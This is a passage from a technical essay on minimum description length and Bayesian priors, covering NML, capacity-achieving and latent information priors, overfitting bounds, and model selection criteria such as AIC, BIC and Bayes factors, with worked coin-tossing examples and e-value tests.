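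Models of enzyme reactions show the same pattern on a smaller scale. For the standard reaction, with three rate constants, the optimal prior puts most of its weight on two edges that are well-known approximations, including the Michaelis–Menten law. For a more complicated reaction with eight rate constants, the optimal prior puts weight on at least five edges, none of which describes the reaction well alone. The worst redundancy under Jeffreys' prior exceeds the expected information by about 14 bits in the smaller model and 28 in the larger.

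### An approximation based on NML

Finding the optimal prior is difficult when there are many parameters. Quinn and colleagues propose an approximation that is easier to sample from. They draw data sets from NML, find the parameter that best fits each one, and use the distribution of these parameters as the prior. When the noise is large, this prior puts extra weight on the edges of the model's range of predictions, because data outside that range are often best fitted by a point on its edge.

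Weighting each best-fitting parameter value by its NML probability gives the optimal prior exactly for a single coin toss. For two tosses, the best-fitting values 0, 1/2 and 1 have NML probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while the optimal weights are 0.441, 0.118 and 0.441. The mixture with NML weights has a worst-case redundancy of 0.799 nats, compared with 0.754 for the optimal prior and 0.981 for Jeffreys' prior.

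For a normal mean in an interval L standard deviations long, the prior is uniform inside the interval and has extra weight at the two ends. The ends together have weight 1/(1 + L/√(2π)), which is 71% for L = 1 and 20% for L = 10. Unlike the optimal prior, this prior covers the whole interval.

### Objections to discrete priors

A discrete prior has only finitely many points, so it almost certainly excludes the true parameter value. Mattingly and colleagues reply that a useful theory may leave out details too small to affect the data. They compare discreteness along a well-measured direction to rounding the parameter to as many digits as one could hope to measure.

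A further reply is that the minimax theorem's guarantee also covers values the prior excludes, because the redundancy never exceeds the capacity for any value of θ. With two tosses, a coin with θ = 0.9 has no prior weight, but its redundancy is only 0.603 nats, lower than for any of the three coins in the prior.

This reply works only up to the planned horizon. Suppose someone uses the two-toss prior and keeps tossing a coin with θ = 0.8. Once both heads and tails have appeared, only θ = 1/2 has any posterior weight, so every later forecast is 1/2. The expected extra loss is then 0.193 nats on every later toss. Under Jeffreys' prior, the forecasts would approach 0.8.

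Another objection is that the prior changes with the planned sample size. After one head, the optimal prior for two tosses assigns probability 16/17, or 0.94, to a second head, while the optimal prior for three tosses assigns 17/19, or 0.89. Two scientists who have seen the same toss and use the same model can therefore disagree just because one plans to toss the coin once more.

Mattingly and colleagues accept this dependence. They regard the number of repetitions as part of the description of the experiment, because repeating a measurement is equivalent to using a more precise instrument. Jeffreys' prior also depends on the experiment, but not on how often it is repeated. Their argument is strongest for models with many parameters, where the amount of data determines which parameters can be measured at all. For a coin, the practical benefit is small once there are many tosses.

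The prior also conflicts with ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the posterior from one experiment becomes the prior for the next. Someone who tosses a coin twice and then decides to toss it again can't get the optimal forecast for three tosses by updating the old posterior. They would have to replace the original prior with the one for three tosses and apply Bayes' theorem to all the data.

Abbott and Machta (2017) answer that users of Jeffreys' prior face the same problem when they combine different kinds of experiment. Fisher information adds across independent experiments, but the square root of the sum is generally not proportional to the square root of either part. The combined experiment therefore has a new prior, and switching to it changes the posterior in a way that Bayes' theorem does not describe.

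The comparison is fair, but the problem is more serious for the discrete prior. Jeffreys' prior allows ordinary updating however many times the same experiment is repeated, while the discrete prior may need replacing after a single extra toss. This hardly matters for an experiment with a fixed design and one final analysis, but it is a drawback when data arrive in stages. Choosing the optimal prior for far more data than will ever arrive is not a safe solution in models with many parameters, because that prior approaches Jeffreys' prior and its bias.

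## In what sense does this guard against overfitting?

The minimax theorems seem to limit how badly a forecaster can overfit, but "worst-case overfitting risk" is not a standard quantity. The phrase could refer to any of three things:

| Quantity | Compared with | Worst case over | Minimax forecaster | Minimax value in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Best fit in hindsight | Data sequences | NML | 2.58 for 100 tosses |
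| Redundancy | True distribution | True θ | Mixture with the capacity-achieving prior | About 2.03 for 100 tosses |
| Next-observation risk | True distribution | True θ | Mixture with a latent information prior | About 0.005 for the toss after 100 |

Low regret rules out the failure of maximum likelihood after three heads. Grünwald and Roos explain that a large enough model can fit every data set perfectly in hindsight, but a single distribution can't, because its probabilities must sum to one. If it fits some sequences well, it must fit others worse. They admit that this shows only that overfitting is less likely than with the hindsight fit. One of their other reasons for using a single distribution is that it can be used for prediction.

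Regret and redundancy are totals over a whole sequence, but people usually want to know how well a model trained on n observations will predict the next one.

### From total loss to the next observation

Redundancy is the sum of the risks of the successive forecasts. Log loss adds up over the tosses, so

redundancy at θ = r₁(θ) + r₂(θ) + … + rₙ(θ),

where rᵢ(θ) is the expected divergence of the forecast for toss i from the true distribution. Under Jeffreys' prior, the first three terms for a two-headed coin are 0.693, 0.288 and 0.182. For a fair coin they are 0, 0.144 and 0.147, so the risk can rise as data accumulate.

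If the observations are independent given θ, the risk averaged over the prior can't rise as observations accumulate. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (Gorle and Weissman, 2026) shows that the average risk of the next forecast equals the information that one more observation would add about θ. Each observation adds no more than the one before, and the decrease equals the information that two further observations would carry about each other. With a uniform prior, the first toss of a coin adds 0.193 nats and the second 0.137. The last of n forecasts therefore has an average risk of at most 1/n of the total information, and so at most capacity/n.

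For the worst θ this can fail. On a fair coin, the capacity-achieving mixture for two tosses has its whole loss on the second toss, so the risk there is all of the capacity and not half of it. The remedy is to average the forecasts themselves. Before toss n, take the forecasts that the mixture would make after 0, 1, …, n − 1 tosses, and predict with their mean. Divergence is convex in the forecast, so the risk of the mean is at most the mean of the risks:

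risk of the averaged forecast ≤ redundancy/n ≤ capacity/n.

For 100 tosses, this is about 0.020 nats. The Jeffreys forecast is a good rule for a single forecast and does better. After n tosses, its risk is about 1/(2n) for most θ, or 0.005 nats for n = 100, and its worst risk is only slightly higher.

The averaged forecast has a weaker guarantee because it includes forecasts made from very few data. If the forecast at step i has a risk of about 1/(2i), the total over n steps is about ½ log n, and dividing by n gives (log n)/(2n) instead of 1/(2n). After 99 heads, the latest Jeffreys forecast gives tails a probability of 0.005, while the average of all 100 forecasts gives it 0.026. Cumulative minimax theory thus limits the risk of the next forecast, but it doesn't identify the best forecast.

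### Priors for the next observation

Minimising the worst-case risk of the next forecast requires a different prior. *Bayesian Predictive Densities Based on Latent Information Priors* (Komaki, 2010) defines a *latent information prior* as one that maximises the information that future observations carry about θ, given the data already observed. For data with finitely many possible values, Komaki proves that a mixture with this prior, or a limit of mixtures, is minimax for the future observations. Limits are necessary because the prior may give the observed data probability zero, which leaves the posterior undefined. Komaki also shows that for any predictor there is a limit of Bayesian predictors that does at least as well at every θ.

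The simplest case has one observed toss and one still to come. The table shows the probability each forecaster gives to a repeat of the first result.

| Forecaster | Probability of a repeat | Risk, fair coin | Risk, two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.667 | 0.059 | 0.405 |
| Capacity-achieving prior, forecasts averaged | 0.721 | 0.108 | 0.328 |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.750 | 0.144 | 0.288 |
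| Latent information prior | 0.800 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Capacity-achieving prior for two tosses | 0.941 | 0.754 | 0.061 |

For each of these forecasters, the worst risk over all θ is the larger of the two figures. The latent information prior puts weights 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 on θ = 0, 1/2 and 1. It happens to be one of the priors that reproduce NML for two tosses, so NML is also minimax for the second toss. But NML is not minimax for the third toss. After two heads, the minimax probability of a third head is 0.848, while NML for three tosses gives 0.871. NML's worst risk on the third toss is 0.200 nats, compared with a minimax value of 0.165.

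Capacity-achieving priors are usually discrete even when the parameter range is continuous, and latent information priors can be too. *An analytic example of latent information prior* (2014) derives one exactly, with all its weight on four points.

With plenty of data, the choice of prior hardly affects the next forecast. Aslan (2006), in *Asymptotically Minimax Bayes Predictive Densities*, shows that after n observations every smooth, positive prior on p parameters has a next-observation risk of p/(2n) to first order, and that the choice of prior changes only the terms of order 1/n². For the coin, the minimax prior at this second order is Beta(α, α) with α = 1 + 1/√6 ≈ 1.41. Its density is lowest at the ends of the range, where the density of Jeffreys' prior is highest.

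Aslan's expansion applies at a fixed θ between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover the endpoints. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the risk is 0.0048 under this prior and 0.0050 under Jeffreys'. For a two-headed coin, the risks are 0.0138 and 0.0050. Jeffreys' prior is therefore safer for a forecaster who can't exclude such coins.

Jeffreys' prior can also be the worse choice. Liang and Barron showed in 2004 that Jeffreys' prior need not give the minimax forecast for a model with unknown location and scale once some data have been observed. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, the reference prior predicted better than Jeffreys' joint prior after two measurements. Aslan notes that the reference prior also has lower risk at every parameter value in large samples. The difference is about 1/(4n²) nats.

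A minimax prior can still be improved on. For models that only shift a fixed distribution in three or more dimensions, Aslan finds that the flat prior is minimax but other priors have lower risk at every parameter value. In one or two dimensions, no prior improves on the flat prior everywhere.

*Relations Between the Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood Distributions and the Latent Information Priors* (Kojima and Komaki, 2014) connects the latent information prior to regret through a variant of conditional NML. This variant still uses the parameter that best fits all the data, but its numerator is the probability of the future data alone. As the number of future observations grows, its redundancy on them approaches the same value at every θ in a closed and bounded set inside the parameter range. As in the proof of the redundancy-capacity theorem, the average redundancy is the information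 under the prior plus the divergence of the Bayesian mixture from the predictor. If this total is the same for every prior, the prior with the most information gives the smallest divergence, so the latent information prior gives the Bayesian forecast closest to this form of NML.

### The Shtarkov sum and learned predictors

So far the forecaster has been a mixture or NML, but machine learning methods more often select the single predictor with the lowest loss on the training data. That predictor's *excess risk* is its expected loss on new data minus that of the best predictor available. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity* (Grünwald and Mehta, 2017) uses a Shtarkov sum to bound the excess risk for any bounded loss.

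Let p be the true distribution of the n training examples x, and let R(f, x) be the total training loss of predictor f minus that of the best predictor. Choose a number η > 0 and turn each predictor into a probability distribution:

q(x | f) = p(x) exp[−ηR(f, x)] / A(f), where A(f) is the expected value of exp[−ηR(f, x)].

Let S be the Shtarkov sum of these distributions, and call (log S)/η the complexity. If g is the predictor chosen from the data, then

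E[exp(−ηR(g, x)) / A(g)] = Σ q(x | g) ≤ S.

The chosen predictor has the lowest training loss, so R(g, x) is at most zero and the exponential is at least one. Hence E[1/A(g)] ≤ S, and taking logarithms gives

E[−log A(g)] / (nη) ≤ complexity/n.

The left side is a softened version of the excess risk and never exceeds it. Grünwald and Mehta bound the true excess risk by multiplying the right side by three and adding a term that depends on how noisy the problem is.

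For log loss with a true model, η = 1 gives the ordinary Shtarkov sum, but A(f) then equals 1 for every f, so the left side is zero and the bound is trivial. A smaller value such as η = 1/2 works. Suppose a fair coin is tossed 100 times and maximum likelihood picks θ between 0.4 and 0.6. The complexity is then about 1.18 nats and the bound on the excess risk is 0.035. The actual excess risk is about 0.005, so the bound holds but is about seven times larger.

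The theorem is mainly useful because it connects different measures of overfitting. *Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure in learning theory, is how closely the best member of a class can match random plus and minus signs. The Shtarkov sum also measures fit to noise, and Grünwald and Mehta express this connection as a bound. For a set of similar predictors, the complexity is at most 6n times the Rademacher complexity plus a term for how much the predictors differ. A larger class can be divided into K such sets, which adds (log K)/η to the bound.

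*PAC-Bayes* bounds come from the same inequality. They limit the risk of a predictor drawn at random from a posterior distribution and grow with the posterior's divergence from a prior. Grünwald and Mehta add a luckiness function to the Shtarkov sum and set it equal to the prior density divided by the posterior density. The sum is then at most one, so the complexity is at most the divergence divided by η.

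How fast the excess risk falls depends on the noise as well as on the complexity. If predictors that are nearly as good as the best one also have nearly the same loss on almost every example, the bound for a finite class shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the worst case.

### When the model is false

The regret bound for NML holds however the data arise, but it compares NML only with members of the model, and these may all predict badly. Suppose a machine alternates heads and tails for 100 tosses. The best coin model, a fair coin, has a loss of 0.693 nats per toss, and NML has a loss of 0.719. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict almost perfectly.

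In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) analyse the cases between assuming that the model contains the true distribution and assuming nothing about the data. The true distribution belongs to a set Φ, and the forecaster competes with the best member of a model Θ, which may be smaller. If Φ equals Θ, the minimax value is the capacity of Θ. If Φ contains every distribution over sequences, the minimax forecaster is NML. In between, Vituri and Feder find that, under regularity conditions, the minimax value is approximately the capacity of Θ, even when Φ is much larger.

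A larger Φ need not make the problem much harder, because the difficult cases are those in or near Θ. Suppose Θ contains the coins with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, Φ contains all coins, and the true θ is 0.8. Over 100 tosses, the best member of Θ, 0.6, loses 9.2 nats more than the truth. A mixture that puts a little weight on the other coins loses only a few nats more than the truth, so its regret relative to Θ is negative.

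This forecaster can use distributions outside Θ, so constructing it requires knowing Φ. Vituri and Feder also study forecasters restricted to mixtures over Θ, which is closer to what a statistician with a false model does.

### Two-part codes that overfit for ever

The guarantees for log loss don't apply to every use of description length. In classification, a two-part code first describes a rule for predicting labels and then lists the examples on which the rule is wrong. Grünwald and Langford showed in 2004 that the rule giving the shortest total description can be worse than the best available one, however much data there is.

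Suppose one feature of each example agrees with the label 90% of the time, and infinitely many others each independently agree with it 75% of the time. With 1,000 examples, the chance that a given 75% feature fits every label is 0.75¹⁰⁰⁰, so one of the first e²⁸⁸ or so will probably do it by luck. If the prior falls off slowly, naming that feature takes about 300 nats, and there are no errors to list. The 90% feature takes few nats to name, but listing its 100 errors takes about 322. MDL therefore selects the 75% feature, which has a 25% error rate on new examples. With more examples, it selects a different 75% feature with the same error rate.

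Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, calculate exactly how bad this can get. They multiply the length of the rule's description by a penalty λ, where λ = 1 is ordinary MDL. If the best rule has error rate L and λ is at most 1, the worst limiting error rate is

1 − exp[−h(L)/λ], with h(L) = −L log L − (1 − L) log(1 − L).

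The example explains the formula. A rule with error rate M can fit n labels perfectly by luck at a cost of about −n log(1 − M) nats, and MDL prefers it when λ times this cost is below n h(L). For larger λ, the limit solves a more complicated equation. When the best rule has an error rate of 10%, the worst limits are:

| Penalty λ | Worst limiting error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.8% |
| 1 (ordinary MDL) | 27.8% |
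| 2 | 16.6% |
| 10 | 11.0% |
| √n | 10% |

No fixed penalty removes the overfitting completely. A penalty that grows like √n removes it, with an extra error that shrinks roughly like 1/√n, but one that grows in proportion to n can be too strong and leave the error rate near 50%.

The failure depends on a false model. The code treats a rule's errors as random noise that no other feature can predict, but in the example the other features together reveal the label. If the noise were independent, the probability of a code being at least 20 nats shorter than the true distribution's would be at most e⁻²⁰. Grünwald and Roos say that MDL's consistency proofs rest on this inequality, which can fail when we replace the true distribution with the best one in a false model.

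They report that Bayesian inference can fail in the same way, and that the problem also appears in linear regression and with some real data sets. With finitely many models, MDL eventually selects the best one, but it may choose very bad ones even at fairly large sample sizes. One repair raises every likelihood to a power η below 1, which has much the same effect as a penalty of 1/η. Ordinary Bayesian updating can't learn η from the data, so choosing it requires a separate procedure, such as the Safe Bayesian algorithm.

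### Very large models

A worst-case bound can also be too loose to be useful. Always predicting heads with probability 1/2 keeps the redundancy for binary data to at most log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats per observation. If a model is so flexible that its capacity for n observations is close to n log 2, the minimax theorem guarantees little more than this. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, argue that this is the case for most models of interest in modern machine learning, although large neural networks often predict well.

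They propose a bound that varies with the true distribution. Take a Bayesian mixture with prior w, and let N be the set of parameters whose divergence from the truth is at most ε² per observation. Then

redundancy/n ≤ ε² + (1/n) log[1/w(N)].

The proof drops the part of the mixture outside N, which can only raise the log loss. This leaves w(N) times a mixture of distributions that are all close to the truth. The factor w(N) adds log[1/w(N)] nats in total to the bound on the redundancy, and by convexity the mixture adds at most ε² per observation. Feder and colleagues call a distribution simple if w(N) is large. Such a distribution has small redundancy even if the capacity of the whole model is huge.

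In the earlier comparison, with 10,000 observations and ε² = 0.0001, the bound on the total redundancy is about 3.9 nats for the singular model, whose divergence is a²b², and 10.5 nats for the regular model, whose divergence is a² + b². Feder and colleagues argue that neural networks have many simple distributions because many parameter settings produce the same predictions. In linear models, by contrast, all distributions are about equally complex.

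PAC-Bayes bounds support a similar explanation. Grünwald and Roos describe networks whose fit hardly changes when the parameters move a little, so a few digits per parameter are enough to describe them. For some real data sets, the number of bits needed gives a non-trivial guarantee about performance on new data.

The non-uniform bound assumes that the truth is in the model, and it applies to a Bayesian mixture, not to a single trained network. Feder and colleagues suggest approximating the mixture by training several networks with a noisy form of gradient descent and combining their predictions. The bound also depends directly on the choice of prior, because w(N) is a prior probability, though Feder and colleagues play down that choice and recommend a nearly uniform prior. In singular models, for example, Jeffreys' prior loses much of the advantage that a uniform prior has for simple distributions.

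A forecaster can also limit the extra loss in simple cases by combining a complex model with a simple one. A Markov chain in which each toss depends on the previous ten has 1,024 parameters. Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the mixture with a Jeffreys prior on each parameter loses about 50 nats more than the true distribution, while the Jeffreys mixture for independent tosses loses about 3 nats more. Giving each mixture half the weight loses at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats more than the better of the two, so on the fair coin the combination loses less than 4 nats more than the true distribution.

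## Do the two approaches choose the same model?

Both MDL and Bayesian inference can also choose between models. With NML, a model's code length for the data is the log loss of its hindsight fit plus its parametric complexity log C. The best model has the shortest code, so it has the largest value of

log m(x) − log C,

where m(x) is the hindsight fit. Bayesians compare the models' mixture probabilities. The ratio of two mixture probabilities is the *Bayes factor*, which multiplies the prior odds between the models to give the posterior odds. The logarithm of a mixture probability is log m(x) minus the mixture's regret, so both methods start from the same measure of fit and subtract a penalty. With Jeffreys' prior, the two penalties have the same large-sample formula,

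(d/2) log(n/2π) + log J,

where d is the number of parameters and J is the integral of the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information. The differences between the methods at the boundary and outside exponential families carry over to model choice.

When comparing many models, Grünwald and Roos also add the length of the code that identifies each model, which is minus the logarithm of the model's prior probability. When comparing only a few, they give each the same prior probability, which adds the same amount to each total.

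### Sixty heads in 100 tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses, and we want to choose between a fair coin and a coin with unknown probability θ of heads. The fair coin has no free parameters, so it has no penalty, and its log loss is 100 log 2 ≈ 69.315 nats. The best-fitting coin, with θ = 0.6, has a log loss of 67.301 nats, so the free parameter improves the fit by 2.014 nats.

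The Jeffreys mixture gives the sequence probability

(1/π) ∫ θ^59.5 (1 − θ)^39.5 dθ,

which corresponds to a log loss of 69.832. Its penalty is therefore 2.531 nats, compared with 2.528 from the large-sample formula.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a penalty of (d/2) log n. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a penalty of d, because it estimates how well the fitted model would predict a new sample of the same size. Compared with the true parameter values, the d fitted values give the observed data a log likelihood that is about d/2 higher on average, and give new data one that is about d/2 lower.

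| Criterion | Penalty | Improvement in fit minus penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.00 | +1.01 | Biased coin |
| Bayes factor, uniform prior | 2.10 | −0.09 | Fair coin |
| BIC | 2.30 | −0.29 | Fair coin |
| Bayes factor, Jeffreys' prior | 2.53 | −0.52 | Fair coin |
| NML | 2.58 | −0.57 | Fair coin |

Only AIC selects the biased coin. The evidence is weak either way. Under Jeffreys' prior, the Bayes factor for the biased coin over the fair coin is 0.596, so someone who started with even odds would give the fair coin a probability of 63%.

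NML and the Jeffreys mixture choose the same model for every possible result of 100 tosses. The improvement in fit is 2.44 nats for 61 heads and 2.91 for 62, and both penalties lie between these values. Both methods therefore select the biased coin only if there are at least 62 heads or 62 tails.

### What BIC leaves out

*Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen* (Lanterman, 2000) derives BIC from Laplace's method by dropping every term that doesn't grow with n. BIC therefore omits two terms of the large-sample formula, −(d/2) log 2π and log J. For the coin these are −0.92 and +1.14, so they nearly cancel, and BIC is slightly more lenient than NML. For a six-sided die they are −4.59 and +2.74, so BIC is stricter. With 100 rolls, its penalty is 11.51 nats, while NML's is 10.08.

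In 1995, David Draper proposed restoring the 2π in BIC. Lanterman reports that this variant is sometimes better than BIC and sometimes worse. For the coin, it approximates NML less well than BIC does. Its penalty is ½ log(100/2π) ≈ 1.38 nats, so it selects the biased coin. Myung and colleagues describe the same formula as an early version of MDL that is essentially equivalent to BIC, but here the two lead to opposite choices.

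Lanterman also notes that the (d/2) log n term comes from averaging the likelihood over the parameters. It appears even if all models have the same prior probability, so it is not a prior against models with many parameters, although it is often read that way. In the regret formula for one parameter, BIC corresponds to a prior density of √(I(θ̂)/2π) at the best-fitting value θ̂, where I is the Fisher information. A normal prior centred on θ̂ has this density there if it carries as much information as a single observation.

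### How often do the criteria find the right coin?

Psychologists often test selection criteria by *model recovery*. They generate data from a known model and count how often each criterion selects it. For 100 coin tosses, we can calculate this rate without simulation by adding up the probabilities of the results that lead to the right choice.

| True coin | AIC | BIC | NML or Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
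| Fair | 86.7% | 96.5% | 97.9% |
| θ = 0.6 | 69.7% | 46.2% | 38.2% |
| θ = 0.7 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 96.6% |

If half the coins are fair and half have θ = 0.6, AIC is right 78% of the time, BIC 71% and NML 68%. If the biased coins have θ = 0.7, BIC and NML are both right about 97% of the time and AIC 93%. So NML is not always better than the simpler criteria at recovering the true model. Its minimax theorem doesn't imply that it should be, because the theorem concerns log loss, and recovery rates depend on which biased coins occur. If the two models are equally likely and θ for the biased coins follows Jeffreys' prior, no other rule is right more often on average than the Bayes factor. The same is true of NML for 100 tosses, because it makes the same choices as the Bayes factor.

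With more data, AIC still selects the biased coin in about 16% of samples from a fair coin, because its penalty doesn't grow. The error rates of the other criteria fall towards zero. But the correct model doesn't always predict better. If θ = 0.6, predicting with a fair coin adds 0.020 nats per toss to the expected log loss, whereas estimating θ from 100 tosses adds only about 0.005. With 100 tosses, a fair coin predicts better only if the true θ is within about 0.05 of one half. Grünwald and Roos describe another kind of MDL code, the switch distribution, designed to combine most of the advantages of AIC and BIC.

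### Models with equally many parameters

AIC and BIC count parameters, so they can't distinguish between models that have equally many and fit equally well. Suppose a third model restricts θ to between 0.4 and 0.6. It has one parameter, like the unrestricted coin, and fits 60 heads in 100 equally well, but its complexity is only 0.96 nats, compared with 2.58 for the unrestricted coin. NML therefore ranks it above the fair coin, by 1.05 nats, and the fair coin above the unrestricted one. Jeffreys' prior on the restricted range gives the same ranking, with a penalty of about 1.2 nats. Whether 60 heads count as evidence against a fair coin depends on which biased coins the alternative model includes.

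The equation of a model matters as well as the range of its parameters. Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004) compare theories of forgetting, including two that give the probability of remembering an item after time t as

- exponential: a e^(−bt);
- hyperbolic: a/(a + t^b).

The exponential and hyperbolic models both have two parameters. Fixing a = 1 simplifies the comparison by leaving each with one. If memory is tested equally often at t = 1 and t = 2, the exponential model can produce any probability at the first test, and the square of that probability at the second. The hyperbolic model always gives 1/2 at the first test, and can give anything from 0 to 1/2 at the second. J is about 4.56 for the exponential model and 1.57 for the hyperbolic one, so the exponential model's complexity is higher by about log(4.56/1.57) ≈ 1.07 nats in large samples, and it must fit better by that much to be selected.

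The large-sample formula can be inaccurate with few data. For ten tosses and θ between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives a complexity of −0.68 nats. The exact value is 0.41, and a complexity can never be negative. With the formula, the restricted model would beat the fair coin on every possible data set, even five heads and five tails. For this range of θ, the formula gives a negative complexity for up to 38 tosses. Myung and colleagues warn that large-sample criteria can mislead in this way and recommend exact NML where it is available.

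### An application to learning curves

Myung and colleagues apply exact NML to a classic experiment on how people learn categories. Participants sorted eight objects, which differed in size, colour and shape, into two groups. There are six essentially different ways to divide the objects evenly, and psychologists want to know which of these types are equally hard to learn. The data are six learning curves. Each curve gives the error rates at 16 stages of practice, with 640 responses per stage. A model assigns the curves to clusters, and all curves in a cluster share the same 16 error probabilities.

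The table shows their results in nats. The last two columns add the AIC and BIC penalties to the same log losses, with n as the total number of responses.

| Clusters | Log loss of best fit | Complexity | NML total | AIC total | BIC total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 16,337 | 70 | 16,408 | 16,353 | 16,425 |
| 1–5, 6 | 15,399 | 126 | 15,525 | 15,431 | 15,575 |
| 1–2, 3–5, 6 | 14,772 | 185 | 14,957 | 14,820 | 15,037 |
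| 1, 2, 3–5, 6 | 14,597 | 237 | **14,834** | 14,661 | **14,950** |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5, 4, 6 | 14,553 | 291 | 14,844 | 14,633 | 14,994 |
| All separate | 14,518 | 343 | 14,861 | **14,614** | 15,047 |

NML and BIC both select four clusters, with types 3, 4 and 5 in one cluster, while AIC keeps all six curves separate. Some of the printed complexities look slightly too high. With 640 responses per stage, the exact Shtarkov sum gives 334 nats for six separate curves rather than the printed 343, but the difference doesn't change which model is chosen.

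Researchers had already found the same four groups by inspecting the curves. The result shows that NML can reproduce expert judgement, but it is weaker evidence than a recovery test because nobody knows the true grouping.

NML also assigns different complexities to groupings with the same number of clusters. A model with two clusters always has 32 parameters, but its complexity is about 124 nats if one cluster contains five curves and the other contains one, and about 129 nats if each contains three. Myung and colleagues find that moving a curve from a smaller cluster to a larger one always lowers the complexity.

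### Improper priors and arbitrary cut-offs

The constant factor in an improper prior cancels from the posterior, but it doesn't cancel from a Bayes factor if only one of the models has the parameter. Suppose 100 measurements with standard deviation 1 have an average of 0.35, and we compare a mean of exactly zero with an unknown mean μ. The free mean improves the fit by 100 × 0.35²/2 ≈ 6.13 nats. If the prior on μ has constant density c, the penalty is

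log[√(100/2π)/c].

Since a flat prior on the whole line has no natural height, c can be anything, and so can the Bayes factor.

If μ is uniform between −K and K, then c = 1/(2K), and the penalty equals NML's complexity when the sample average is restricted to the same range. With K = 10, the penalty is 4.38 nats and both methods select the model with a free mean. With K = 1,000, it is 8.98 nats and both select the model with a mean of zero, even though the sample average is 3.5 standard errors from zero. Whatever the data, both methods select the zero-mean model once K is large enough, which statisticians call the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

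The usual remedy is to set aside some initial data and compare the models only on the rest, as in conditional NML. The constant then cancels, but the choice can depend on which observation comes first. Here, with one measurement x₁ set aside, the free mean's advantage is

6.13 − ½ log 100 − x₁²/2.

This is 3.82 nats if x₁ = 0 and −0.68 if x₁ = 3.

The same problem can arise for the coin under a different stopping rule. Suppose the experimenter planned to toss until the 60th head, which came on toss 100. There is now no limit on the length of a sequence, and the total hindsight fit of the sequences of length N shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, so the Shtarkov sum is infinite. Jeffreys' prior for this design is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), which is improper. Myung and colleagues note that NML depends on the stopping rule, and Jeffreys' prior does too. Someone who uses the Beta(1/2, 1/2)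 prior regardless of the design still gets a Bayes factor of 0.596.

### Tests that allow more data

Scientists often decide whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far, which can invalidate an ordinary significance test. An *e-value* measures evidence against a null hypothesis without this problem. It is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The product of e-values from successive independent experiments is also an e-value, even if earlier results influenced the decision to continue.

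If the null hypothesis is a single distribution p, then q(x)/p(x) is an e-value for any predictor q, because its expected value under p is the sum of q(x), which is at most 1. For 60 heads in 100 tosses, the e-values against a fair coin are 0.596 for the Jeffreys mixture and 0.567 for NML, so neither provides evidence of bias. Both need at least 67 heads or 67 tails to reach 20, whereas an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level needs only 61. But an experimenter can check the Jeffreys ratio after every toss and stop at any time, because the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5% if the coin is fair. The same bound holds up to toss 100 for NML designed for 100 tosses. It is not guaranteed if NML is recomputed for each new number of tosses, because the resulting forecasts don't belong to one distribution.

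A null hypothesis with unknown parameters is harder to test. Giuffrida, Garlaschelli and Grünwald (2025), in *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values*, study two groups of binary observations. Under the null hypothesis, both groups have the same unknown probability of success. Given the total number of successes, every arrangement of them is then equally likely. Their e-value uses this fact:

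e = (q's probability of the observed arrangement, given the total) × (number of possible arrangements),

where q is a predictor that allows the groups to differ. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is exactly 1, whatever the common probability. For two groups of two, with two successes in one and none in the other, e is 2 if q is a uniform mixture for each group, 2.45 with Jeffreys' prior and 2.67 with NML. With one success in each group, the values are 0.5, 0.27 and 0.17.

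Giuffrida and colleagues then measure the evidence lost by not knowing the true probabilities. They call this loss regret, and define it as the expected shortfall in the log e-value compared with the best e-value for the true pair of probabilities. The hypothesis that the groups differ has one more parameter than the null hypothesis, so the regret should grow like ½ log m, where m is the size of each group. In their calculations, with m between 600 and 1,800, a Beta(3/2, 3/2) prior achieves this rate for probabilities away from 0 and 1. Under Jeffreys' prior, the regret grows faster, even for some probabilities well away from 0 and 1. They conclude that Jeffreys' prior is not optimal for worst-case regret in this test, although it is asymptotically minimax for predicting the data.

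This happens because the e-value divides by q's probability of the total number of successes. Jeffreys' prior often puts one group's probability near 0 and the other's near 1, which makes a total near half the observations quite likely. The density of the average of the two probabilities is infinite at 1/2. The e-value is therefore smaller when the total is near half. This evidence is numerical, and the loss may be mild. A rough calculation suggests that the extra regret grows only like log log m, and only when the two true probabilities add up to about 1.

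### Confidence sequences from regret

Regret bounds also give *confidence sequences*, which are sets of parameter values, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. Clerico and colleagues split the gap between the log likelihoods of the best-fitting and true parameters into two parts. One part is the regret of any forecaster we like. The other is how much less log loss that forecaster has than the true parameter, and with probability at least 95% it stays below log 20 at every sample size. So we can keep every θ whose log likelihood is within

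regret + log 20

of the maximum.

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Jeffreys forecaster's regret is 2.53 nats, and the set runs from θ = 0.43 to 0.75. A standard 95% interval for a fixed 100 tosses runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. The set is wider because it allows the experimenter to check the data after every toss. A forecaster with lower regret gives a narrower set, so minimising regret also helps someone who only wants to estimate θ.

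NML has the lowest worst-case regret at the sample size it is designed for, but a confidence set that must hold at every sample size needs a single forecaster, so Clerico and colleagues use Bayesian mixtures. They need only a bound on the forecaster's regret and never have to run it. For regression models with a fixed sample size and predictor variables that don't depend on the outcomes, they can even give this hypothetical forecaster the true parameter. Under conditions on the curvature of the log likelihood, this removes the log n term from the width of the set.

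## Does the equivalence make description length Bayesian?

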